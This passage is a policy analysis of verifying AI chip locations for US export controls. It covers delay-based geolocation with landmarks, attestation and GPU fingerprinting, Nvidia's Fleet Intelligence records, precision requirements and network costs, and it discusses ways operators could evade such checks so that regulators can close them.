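US rules restrict some companies wherever they operate. BIS maintains an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and its chip rules also depend on where a buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If a restricted Chinese company opened a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur through a subsidiary, its chips would pass an exclusion proof, which would show only that they were not in China. A city-level reading would not distinguish them from the chips of lawful operators nearby.

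A site-level reading would give an address, which is useful only if an investigator can match it to a lease, a company filing or another record of who is there. Even then, the investigator may not be able to tell which operator has the chips, because several often rent space in the same building. Megaspeed, for example, kept its servers in data centres that other firms owned.

The more direct approach is to examine the buyer before the sale. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters run "enhanced know-your-customer checks" in high-risk cases. The exporter would collect the buyer's registration number, parent companies, beneficial owners with their shareholdings, directors, intended use and facility addresses. It would then screen these against the Entity List and other government lists, probably with commercial software that searches for hidden corporate links. Independent auditors could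 verify that exporters had done this, and BIS could find missing reports by comparing those it received with licence and shipment records.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective. The software depends on the quality of its company data, and sophisticated buyers may conceal their owners behind several layers of companies. The checks also take place before export, so they don't show what happens to the chips afterwards. Precise location can help fill that gap. For example, a buyer might pass the screening and declare a site in Penang, but its chips might later reply from a building in Kuala Lumpur that a restricted company occupies. The ownership records alone would show no sign of a problem and the location alone would show only an unexplained move, but an investigator with both would have good reason to ask questions.

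### Chips that Chinese developers rent

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In opening the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

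Location checks can help against smuggling but not against remote use, however precise they are, because a rented chip stays in the same place whoever the customer is. Opponents sometimes treat this as a reason to reject location checks altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is meaningful only in context, and that supplying the context would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. This is a fair objection to using location to infer who benefits from a chip, but it is much weaker against an exclusion proof, which needs only a list of countries as context.

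For years, US export rules reflected the same distinction between having a chip and using it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. Data centres could therefore rent out chips without a licence to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required one.

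To enforce the November rule, which now restricts part of that business, an enforcer needs to know how much computing capacity an operator provides and to whom, rather than where the chips are. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of computing speed. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Operators must add up the capacity they provide to all companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work over a network count together, so splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the limit. The rule also covers later changes of use. If an operator switched from Malaysian to Chinese customers, a transfer that was lawful before could need a licence even if the chips had not moved.

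To check compliance, the operator must identify its customers and their owners. It can use much the same screening that Avellar and Grunewald propose for chip buyers. Sometimes it must also know what a customer is using the chips for, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. So if two Chinese companies rent the same number of chips in the same building, only one of them might count towards the limit.

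To measure how much computing each customer receives, Avellar and Grunewald suggest audits of cloud companies' allocation logs and bills. The calculation is

*total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips*

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at a numerical precision common in AI training. A customer that used 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training a model.

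These audits also have weaknesses. A customer could divide its work among several cloud companies, which would then have to share information to see the total. A front company could rent the chips for someone else, and some dangerous uses may need too little computing to stand out. Avellar and Grunewald class audits of customers' computing as "relatively invasive", because auditors must see logs and billing records, whereas they class delay measurement as "not invasive". A government that wants to control remote use has to accept that intrusion, because asking for more precise locations would expose the operator's sites without revealing how the chips are used remotely.

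### What an international cap would need

A treaty that capped the computing power used for AI would require a different kind of check. Inspectors would have to count chips everywhere, including in the United States and China. An exclusion proof would be almost useless to them, because no country would be off limits to chips. Avellar and Grunewald expect that methods developed for export control could later help to monitor international agreements, but those methods would have to provide new kinds of information.

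If the treaty set a total for each country, inspectors would need to assign every declared chip to one country and count it only once. Country-level placement proofs could do this in most of the world if each reply included the chip's identity. Near borders, inspecting the chip at its declared address might be easier than measuring its location more precisely. The totals would be reliable only if every chip were declared.

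A limit on individual clusters would require readings accurate to a few kilometres. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres covers about 31,000 square kilometres. Centred on Singapore, it would include all the data centres on the island, on the Indonesian island of Batam and in much of Johor. A circle with a radius of three kilometres covers 28 square kilometres, which might contain a single large campus.

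Even then, inspectors would know only that the chips were close together. O'Gara and colleagues note that it is already hard to tell where one cluster ends, and that developers are interested in training models across several smaller clusters in different places. Neighbouring chips may therefore be doing unrelated work, and chips in distant cities may be training the same model. Enforcing a limit on training would require evidence about network connections or workloads as well as locations.

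Undeclared chips are a harder problem, because delay measurement can locate only a chip that replies, and a government hiding a cluster would keep it off the network. Avellar and Grunewald draw a lesson from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early system relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities. This contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to judge each country on a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities. For AI chips, inspectors could start with manufacturers' production and sales records and look for chips that no country had declared. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few companies dominate the supply chain, which would make this more practical. It would still depend on cooperation from chipmakers in every participating country, including China.

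A treaty check would also face stronger opponents. IAPS thinks some treaty checks would need to withstand states that will spend heavily to cheat and do not mind being discovered, not just companies that want to avoid being caught. Greater precision makes this harder because inspectors would need landmarks inside China to locate chips there to within a few kilometres, and the government could tamper with those landmarks. An export regulator can avoid that risk by putting its landmarks in friendly countries and checking only whether a chip is near one of them.

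### The coarsest precision that answers the question

To choose the precision, a regulator can describe the breach it wants to detect and ask what that breach would change. If the chip would move, the regulator should measure the distance from its lawful position to the nearest unlawful one, subtract an allowance for the distance to the landmark, and accept the coarsest reading that is reliably within the remaining distance. If only the owner, customer or workload would change, the regulator should ask for records of those instead of location data.

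The regulator should set the required precision place by place. A single standard strict enough for Gdansk would demand an error below 65 kilometres in Sydney, where a reading could be wrong by several thousand kilometres without confusing Australia with China. Where a border is too close for delay measurement, as in northern Singapore, the regulator can require an address and inspections for chips there without tightening the check for everyone else. It can also start with a coarse reading everywhere and ask for a finer one only when something looks wrong.

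A regulator checking whether a chip in Johor has gone to China can accept an error of several hundred kilometres. If the chip's licence ties it to one building, the regulator needs a reading accurate to less than a kilometre, or an on-site inspection. To find out whether a Chinese company is renting the chip, the regulator needs the operator's customer records.

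## Measuring location by signal delay

A regulator can get the coarser of these readings by timing ordinary internet messages between a landmark and the chip. Network researchers have studied this technique for more than twenty years, and according to Semiconductor Engineering, companies already use it to check that data stays in the right country. IAPS points out that most published schemes are designed to catch fairly mild cheating, such as a cloud company moving customers' data abroad to save money. A smuggler has much more to gain, so a scheme that works well in these studies might still fail against one.

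### One measurement, step by step

In a later design document, IAPS adapts the technique to AI chips. Simplified, a check runs like this:

1. The operator opens its firewall to the landmarks' traffic, and the server that holds the chip makes an encrypted connection to a landmark.
2. The landmark sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and records the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server sends back the signed reply.
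4. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature. The difference between the two times is the round-trip time.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
6. The landmark converts that time into a distance bound.

The number has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the operator could have the chip sign it in advance, leave the signed reply on an ordinary computer near the landmark, and ship the chip to China. The landmark keeps the shortest time because congestion can only slow a reply, so the fastest of 20 replies is the closest to the true travel time. It times the replies with its own clock because the operator controls the clock in the chip's server.

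Most GPUs cannot run this exchange alone, so the server's central processor (CPU) handles the messages and passes on what the GPU has signed. IAPS wants safeguards that stop the CPU from copying the GPU's credentials or using them remotely, since otherwise the landmark might be timing a server that no longer holds the chip. Data centres that keep their servers off the internet cannot take part. For them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the audits and certifications that the Chip Security Act would also accept.

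### From milliseconds to kilometres

The distance bound is

*D = v × (T − p) ÷ 2*

where *D* is the greatest possible distance from the landmark to the chip, *v* is the assumed signal speed, *T* is the round-trip time, and *p* is the time the chip needs to produce its reply. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance once in each direction. The outward and return routes can differ without affecting the bound, since neither can be shorter than the straight line.

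Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds about 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance at fibre speed, or 150 at vacuum speed.

The processing time, *p*, matters because it lengthens the measured delay just as travel time does. If a chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign its reply and the regulator makes no allowance for this, the bound grows by 200 kilometres at fibre speed. This inconveniences the operator but does not help a cheat. Allowing too much time is more dangerous. If the regulator subtracts 5 milliseconds and the operator finds a way to sign in 3, the chip can be 200 kilometres farther away than the bound permits. A careful regulator would subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the reply, or nothing.

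This makes slow identification methods poorly suited to timing. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a secret key. The chip runs a test program whose results depend on those differences, and each run takes about 2.9 seconds. Finishing 1 per cent early would gain a chip 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres at fibre speed. Tee and Happel warn that an operator could exploit an inconsistent running time, or speed the program up by running the chip faster than its normal rate.

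### A landmark in Osaka

IAPS illustrates the calculation with a landmark in Osaka and two chips bought by Japanese companies. One chip runs in central Tokyo. The other buyer resold its chip to a restricted Chinese company, which runs it in Shanghai. The travel times are averages that a network company measured between data centres in those cities, so they don't include signing time.

| Where the chip is | Actual distance from Osaka | One-way time | Bound at fibre speed | Bound at vacuum speed |
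|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 400 km | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 1,360 km | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

IAPS concludes from the 933-kilometre bound that the Tokyo chip is not plausibly in China. This is geographically correct, but by less than 30 kilometres, or about a quarter of a millisecond of round-trip time. The Chinese territory nearest to Osaka, a strip of Jilin province bordering Russia and North Korea, is about 960 kilometres away. If the chip also took 2 milliseconds to sign its reply, the bound would rise to 1,133 kilometres and the chip would fail the location check.

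If the regulator makes the more cautious assumption that the signal could have travelled at vacuum speed, the same delay no longer rules out China. The chip could be anywhere within a circle of 1,400 kilometres around Osaka, which includes the port of Dalian, the eastern end of Shandong and the centre of Shanghai, about 40 kilometres inside the edge.

The Shanghai chip fails at either speed, since even the smaller circle covers most of China. But a chip in Tokyo with a slow connection could produce the same reading, so the reading does not show that the chip is in Shanghai.

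IAPS favours fibre speed as the starting point because nearly all internet traffic travels through fibre. But radio and laser links through the air or space carry signals at close to vacuum speed, so an operator with such a link could make a chip appear closer than it is. Using vacuum speed in the calculation prevents this, because nothing travels faster, but it also makes more chips fail the check when their operators have reported their locations truthfully.

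A closer landmark would solve the problem in this example, but IAPS assumed for the exercise that Tokyo had none. The nearest Chinese territory is about 1,080 kilometres from Tokyo, so a landmark in Tokyo could rule out China if the chip replied within 7.2 milliseconds, even assuming the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in the same city should easily reply within that time.

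### How quickly the chip must reply

A landmark can rule out a forbidden territory only if *D* is less than *b*, the distance from the landmark to that territory. The reply must therefore arrive within *2b ÷ v*, plus whatever processing time the regulator allows.

The table applies this to landmarks in the centres of several cities. It uses distances to the border and allows nothing for processing.

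| Landmark and forbidden territory | Distance | Longest round trip at fibre speed | Longest round trip at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Osaka, China | 960 km | 9.6 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Seoul, China | 360 km | 3.6 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Gdansk, Russia | 65 km | 0.65 ms | 0.43 ms |
| Singapore, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.13 ms |

Even in perfectly straight fibre, a signal's round trip between a chip in Tokyo and Osaka uses 4 milliseconds of this time. If the limit is calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, that leaves 2.4 milliseconds for bends in the cable, network equipment and signing. The actual round trip took 9.33 milliseconds.

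A check that a chip in Singapore is not in China can tolerate both a substantial detour in the operator's connection and several milliseconds of signing time. In Seoul, a landmark in the city should still suffice if the chip signs quickly and the traffic stays local. Near Gdansk, half a millisecond of unexplained processing could determine whether a chip passes. Distinguishing Singapore from Malaysia would leave a fifth of a millisecond for all processing and network delays, so a specification that required this would probably fail many honest operators.

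### Detours and false failures

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, because its path depends on commercial arrangements between network companies as well as geography. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York, cities about 7,500 kilometres apart, and found that it travelled 11,050 kilometres by way of Stockholm and Munich. In its ping data, the round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averages about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. At fibre speed, a round trip of 356 milliseconds shows only that the two ends are within 35,600 kilometres of each other. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the measurement does not rule out any location.

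Honest chips will therefore fail some checks, especially strict ones. IAPS tried the vacuum-speed limit on real ping times and thought that false failures would occur often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". This figure came from informal experiments with a particular set of landmarks, so it is not a reliable estimate of a finished system's failure rate. More landmarks near data centres would lower the rate, but a regulator who adopted the vacuum-speed limit without adding them could expect many failures unrelated to smuggling.

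Calibration can tighten the estimates. In the design document, IAPS suggests that landmarks regularly ping one another. Because the landmarks' positions are known, these pings show how delay relates to distance on the surrounding networks. The measurements are then used to fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of the observed distances below it. If traffic between Osaka and other Japanese cities usually takes twice as long as it would over straight fibre, the curve would bring the 933-kilometre bound for Tokyo closer to the true distance of 400 kilometres.

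Unlike the physical bound, the calibrated distance is a statistical estimate. About one in twenty of the calibration observations lay beyond the curve, and the readings of an operator with an unusually good connection might lie beyond it every time. A regulator could reasonably use calibrated distances to decide which readings deserve attention, but the physical bound is safer for a formal finding that a chip is outside China.

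### What several landmarks add

If several landmarks time the same chip, it must lie where their circles overlap. Suppose timing shows that a chip is within 100 kilometres of each of two landmarks, which are 150 kilometres apart. Each circle covers about 31,000 square kilometres, but the overlap covers about 4,500. It is a lens about 130 kilometres long and 50 wide. A third landmark to one side would usually shrink this area further.

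One circle is often enough to prove that a chip is outside China. If one landmark's circle excludes China, more circles cannot change that answer and only narrow down where the chip is. The circle around Osaka, with a radius of 933 kilometres, covers 2.7 million square kilometres, including most of Japan and South Korea, so someone who saw only that reading would learn very little about the operator's sites. If landmarks in Tokyo, Nagoya and Sendai also timed the chip, their combined readings might reveal which metropolitan area it is in.

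The number of landmarks in a network can be chosen separately from the number that time each chip. A dense network makes it more likely that some landmark is close enough for the chip to pass, and the check can stop after that one pass. In the IAPS design, the first landmark instead sends the chip's address to others near the chip's claimed location, and all of them time the chip. This is right for a placement proof but collects more measurements than an exclusion proof needs.

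Even an exclusion proof benefits from a few extra landmarks, because a single landmark may be faulty or compromised. IAPS recommends a method of combining readings that still works when a fraction of the landmarks report false times. A regulator might require two independent landmarks to rule out China, and keep only the fact that both did.

### Accuracy in published measurements

The most precise results come from places with many landmarks. IAPS cites 2023 work by Ma and colleagues that achieved a median error under 10 kilometres with excellent landmark coverage. Its design document cites two other experiments. In 2022, Kohls and Diaz located targets in Europe with a median error under 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 machines. In 2024, Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

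All three research teams estimated a position and measured how far it was from the true one. A median error of 10 kilometres means that half the estimates were off by more than that, but it doesn't show how large the largest errors were. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, even a 1 per cent rate of large errors would put 100 chips in the wrong place. To specify an exclusion proof, a regulator would need to know how often a chip outside the forbidden countries fails and how often a chip inside one passes. Neither rate can be worked out from a median error. Errors may also be larger in Southeast Asia than the results from Europe and the United States suggest. IAPS notes that internet providers in countries with less developed networks sometimes route domestic traffic through other countries.

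More recent measurements involve AI chips. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs from cloud providers and tested whether a customer could confirm the GPUs' locations without the provider's help. For two of the GPUs, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices, or probes, whose registered positions anyone can look up.

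The first was a B200. The nearest probe measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the server within 79 kilometres of the probe. Together, 168 probes placed the server within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named. Alpay and Alpay discarded a 169th probe because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered position, which suggests that its owner had registered it in the wrong place. Including it could have spoiled the result.

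For an older V100, they used almost as many probes (167), but the closest reliable one gave a circle of 298 kilometres. The estimate fell within 270 kilometres of the declared site. The number of landmarks evidently matters less than whether one is nearby.

Signal delays can leave a server's location uncertain when landmark coverage is poor. Alpay and Alpay tried to measure delays from a server in Sofia, Bulgaria, to 48 landmarks and got results from 30. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The measurements ruled out Sydney, Singapore and New York but not Reykjavik, about 3,700 kilometres from Sofia. Alpay and Alpay had to use the server's internet provider and other network records to settle on Sofia.

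| Test | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, cited by IAPS | Dense coverage | Median error under 10 km |
| Kohls and Diaz, cited by IAPS | 80 in Europe | Median error under 100 km |
| Sheng and colleagues, cited by IAPS | 450 in the United States | Similar to Kohls and Diaz |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 168 used | Within 44 km of the claimed site; smallest circle 79 km |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site; smallest circle 298 km |
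| Alpay and Alpay, Sofia server | 30 of 48 gave results | Smallest circle 3,168 km |

The B200 and V100 tests are useful evidence that delay can locate a working AI server, but they were fairly easy. Alpay and Alpay treated the provider's claimed site as the true one. The 11 false locations they ruled out were spread around the world, so they did not test whether delay can separate neighbouring countries. For the B200, they timed a reply from an open network port on the server rather than a reply signed by the GPU. Including the signing in the round trip could have given a larger circle.

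The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promises precision of about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. The smallest circle in the B200 test matched this almost exactly, while the V100's was nearly four times as large and the one in Sofia was 40 times as large. The claim is realistic for a chip close to a landmark, but a regulator could not write this figure into a worldwide rule today.

### The H100 demonstration and other trials

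Supporters of location checks often cite a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the developers used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres, to provide the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary but successful. The demonstration is good evidence that the check can work with chips already on the market and doesn't require building a landmark network from scratch. It does not help in deciding how precisely chips must be located, because neither account gives an error in kilometres or the number of chips involved.

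Google's servers may not be ideal landmarks, because cloud companies' private networks can add delay. IAPS therefore recommends data centres with direct connections to the chip users' internet providers. A regulator could start quickly with rented cloud servers and replace the ones that gave poor readings.

Nvidia has also built a check of this kind. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the company demonstrated it privately before its release as an optional software update. The software times messages between a customer's chips and servers that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia official said it would locate chips about as precisely as other internet-based services do. That could mean anything from a city to a large region, so a regulator who wanted to rely on the software would have to ask Nvidia for measured error rates by country.

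None of these trials tested whether a capable operator could cheat, but a project by Lucid Computing, a company that develops location checks, may do so. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial on two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without letting Lucid review them in advance, and the partners have promised to publish failures as well as successes. One goal is to detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location. There are no results yet, and sixteen chips at a single institute will not show how a worldwide network performs, but independent attacks would be an improvement on demonstrations run by supporters and vendors.

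### Where to put landmarks, and what they cost

A landmark is an ordinary server with a precise clock and strong protection against tampering, so the regulator or chipmaker could rent most of them. IAPS would start with landmarks in the countries that legally import the most AI chips, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries. South Korea and Taiwan would need particularly dense coverage. Avellar and Grunewald would make chipmakers responsible for the network, and estimate that developing the chips' firmware would cost under $1 million. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the firmware update would be much work for Nvidia.

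Estimates of the network's size and cost differ widely, even within IAPS. Its 2024 study estimates that there would be several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and then $2,000 to $6,500 a year, but calls these figures extremely tentative. On that basis, the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald give the same annual range but attribute it to the 2024 study, whose own figures are much lower.

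The landmark estimates are compatible if they describe different tasks. The 2024 study's estimate of several dozen is for an exclusion proof, while the larger estimate assumes landmarks near major data centres around the world. AI Frontiers similarly says that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy globally. A placement proof would require even more landmarks because, according to the 2024 study, resisting manipulation might take several at different sites within each city of interest.

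The difference in price is harder to explain. The lower estimate covers data-centre fees and maintenance, so it probably leaves out most of the staff, security and software that a government would want. The table shows how much each assumption affects the cost, excluding set-up.

| Number of landmarks | Annual cost at $2,000–$6,500 each | Annual cost at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100,000–$325,000 | $1.25 million |
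| 100 | $200,000–$650,000 | $2.5 million |
| 500 | $1 million–$3.25 million | $12.5 million |

About 50 landmarks at the higher price, or $1.25 million a year, seems a sensible starting point for an exclusion proof. A government could then add landmarks where chips in permitted locations failed the check too often. Each year, the most expensive network in the table would cost half of 1 per cent of the $2.5 billion that the servers in the Super Micro case were worth. But it would add substantially to BIS's costs. One year of the network would cost slightly more than the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to cost the government from 2026 to 2031.

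### When the operator changes the delay

The operator controls the equipment around the chip and can delay its replies. At fibre speed, each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the upper bound on the chip's distance, so a measurement that could have placed it in a particular city may instead cover several countries.

An exclusion proof is safe from this as long as the regulator sets a fixed time limit and treats a late reply as a failure, as IAPS recommends.

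A placement proof is easier to undermine. Suppose a chip is registered in Johor Bahru but the operator has moved it to Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark is in Singapore. The circle around Singapore must have a radius of at least 300 kilometres to reach the chip, so it also contains Johor Bahru. If officials passed every chip whose declared address lay inside the circle, this one would pass without any tampering. They would also need to require a small circle, for example by demanding a reply within 1 millisecond. The chip in Kuala Lumpur could not meet that limit, but some honest operators in Johor Bahru with indirect connections might not either. Raising the limit to accommodate them would sacrifice the precision that a placement proof needs.

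Even with several landmarks, an operator could shift the estimate of the chip's position towards a false location by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS considers this much harder than delaying every reply equally, but possible for a determined state.

An operator might also have a faster connection than the regulator assumed. If the regulator calculates at fibre speed and the signal travels at close to vacuum speed, the chip can be up to one and a half times as far away as the calculated limit. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds could then be up to 750 kilometres away instead of 500. China is 2,000 kilometres away, so the check would still prove that the chip is not there. But the same error would make it impossible to confirm that a chip near the Johor Strait was on the Singapore side.

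## Tying a location to a chip: attestation and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A delay measurement locates only the machine that replied. If an operator ships 1,000 B200s from Johor Bahru to Shenzhen and leaves one ordinary server behind, a landmark in Singapore can accurately measure the delay to that server, but the measurement won't show where the B200s are.

A location measurement is evidence about a particular chip only if the reply contains something no other chip could produce. Attestation uses a secret key inside the chip for this, and researchers are also trying to recognise chips by small physical differences. The main system in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It records attestation results and locations, but Nvidia has not published enough to show that the two are securely connected.

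### How a chip proves its identity

Each chip holds a private key, which it uses to sign messages. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures but not to make them. Nvidia outlines the procedure in its *Architecture Overview* of the attestation software. With some detail filled in, it runs like this:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
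2. The GPU reports measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a short digest calculated from the code, so changing the code changes the digest.
3. The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce with its private key. Software on the server sends the result to the verifier with the chip's certificate.
4. The verifier traces the certificate back to Nvidia, makes sure Nvidia has not revoked it, and checks the signature and the nonce.
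5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia has signed for that firmware build.
6. The verifier returns a verdict, which is a pass if everything matches.

In Fleet Intelligence, the verifier is Nvidia's own Remote Attestation Service. The reference values come from files called Reference Integrity Manifests, which Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip signed the reply, which chip it was, and that its firmware matches a version Nvidia released. The nonce shows that the signature is new. The verdict that Nvidia stores for each GPU includes a device identifier, the hardware model, the firmware version, the state of the certificate and any measurements that did not match. It does not record the chip's location, owner or customer. A B200 stolen in Johor and installed in Shenzhen would still pass, as would one that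 had a new owner or was rented by a Chinese company.

For attestation to also show where a chip is, the landmark must time the signed reply itself. If timing and attestation were separate checks, the server in Johor could pass both by answering the timing messages on its own, then forwarding the attestation request to the chip in Shenzhen and passing back its genuine signature. When the landmark times the signed reply, the trip to Shenzhen and back adds to the measured delay.

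### Recognising a chip without its key

A timed signature proves the chip's location only if nobody has copied the key. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its key protections to withstand advanced attackers with physical access. Such an attacker might be able to extract a key with a laser scanning microscope or a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip's circuits. Tee and Happel do not report that anyone has done this to an Nvidia GPU. But if a smuggler extracted the B200's key, the ordinary server in Johor could sign replies as if it were the B200, and would pass even a timed attestation.

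Their alternative, fingerprinting, relies on small manufacturing differences that affect how quickly each part of a chip works. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each waits. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so the operator cannot reuse an old answer.

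To test this, Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds (480 runs). For each GPU and seed, they registered eight of the ten fingerprints, then tried to identify the chip from the other two by finding the closest registered fingerprint. They identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 97.3 to 99.5). When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they identified every GPU correctly (interval: 98.5 to 100).

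These are promising results from a small sample. The better result does not rule out an error rate of 1.5 per cent, which would misidentify 1,500 chips in a fleet of 100,000. Telling that many chips apart should also be harder than telling 24 apart. But a location check would usually start with a claim about which chip was answering, so the verifier would only have to compare the fingerprint with that chip's records. To rely on that comparison, a regulator would need to know how often the right chip fails and how often a wrong one passes, and Tee and Happel do not estimate either rate.

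They also have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same when a chip ages, changes temperature or moves to another data centre. They have not ruled out that someone could simulate a chip well enough to imitate it. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check.

Registration would also take time. Because each check needs a new seed, someone must record the chip's answers to all the future seeds before selling it. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, as in the test, daily checks over five years would require almost 12 hours of registration per chip, and monthly checks about 23 minutes.

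Fingerprinting could help a regulator confirm that the real chip is still running, even if someone has copied its key. It can't yet help locate the chip, because each run is too slow for precise timing.

An earlier version of the idea appears in *DRAWNAPART* (2022), a paper on online tracking by Laor and colleagues, which describes how a website could distinguish computers with identical GPUs. The site had the GPU draw several points at once, stalled one of its processing units, and timed the result. Physical fingerprints could be even more persistent than keys, because an operator who refuses to let a chip sign a message still cannot easily change how fast each part of the chip runs.

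### From the server to Nvidia's cloud

Fleet Intelligence depends on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each GPU server. The agent gets data about the GPUs through Nvidia's driver and a management program called DCGM, and data about the rest of the server from the operating system. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page for the agent, it combines this data into a health report, which it can keep on the server, write to a file or send elsewhere.

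To connect a server to Nvidia's cloud, an administrator creates a token on Nvidia's website and gives it to the agent. The agent exchanges the token for a longer-lasting credential and stores the internet addresses where it should send data and request nonces. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the server appears in the operator's online dashboard within about five minutes. The agent reports in near real time, and each export contains a machine identifier, the time, details of the machine and its latest readings. Attestation runs once a day or when the operator asks for it.

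Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so an operator can inspect what leaves its servers. The agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings. But the operator controls the server and could run an altered version, so most of what the agent reports is only as reliable as the operator. Attestation is the exception, because the operator cannot forge the chip's signature.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says that Nvidia's servers keep the data for 365 days by default, but that customers can change this. If an operator under investigation could shorten the period, it could limit how far back an auditor could look. A regulator relying on these records would have to set a minimum retention period.

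### What the service records

Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*, a technical reference for programmers retrieving a server's record, has the fullest list of fields. The table combines that list with the agent's published description (Nvidia, 2026) and source code from April 2026. A UUID is a long identifier meant to be unique.

| What the fields describe | Fields |
|---|---|
| Each GPU | UUID, serial number, chassis serial number, board and bus numbers, model, memory size, firmware version |
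| Attestation of each GPU | Device identifier, hardware model, nonce, firmware version, certificate status, mismatched measurements, verdict |
| The server | Node UUID, system UUID, machine and boot identifiers, hostname, disk identifiers, hardware (MAC) addresses of network cards |
| Place | Country, region, city, latitude, longitude, compute zone |
| Network addresses | Public internet address, private address, address of each listed network interface |
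| The operator's own groupings | Compute zone, node group, tags |
| GPU activity | Utilisation, memory use, clock speed, power, temperature, error events |
| Other activity | Processor, memory, disk and network use; state of the InfiniBand network that links servers |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, driver, agent, container software and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform |
| Dates and status | Enrolment, removal, last start, last update, last integrity check, whether the agent is online |

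The agent also has a component that monitors the processes running on a GPU. Nvidia turned it off by default in version 1.3.0, according to its *Releases* page, but operators can choose which components to run.

The record has no field for the chip's owner or the customer renting it. But Nvidia knows which organisation's account each server belongs to, and operators sometimes put customers' names in hostnames or tags. Utilisation and power readings, which the next section covers, reveal more about how customers use the chips.

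A shorter inventory report is more relevant to an audit of where chips are. It lists each server's location, network addresses, GPU serial numbers and attestation result, and the dates the operator enrolled and removed it. It leaves out utilisation, power and temperature. An operator can therefore give an auditor the records needed to check its chips' identities and reported locations without sharing data about their workloads, although Nvidia receives both kinds of data.

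Nvidia can also sign the inventory report, an option it describes in *Get inventory report*. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the file came from Nvidia and that nobody has edited it since. It does not verify the contents, so if an altered agent sent Nvidia a false serial number, Nvidia would sign a report containing that number.

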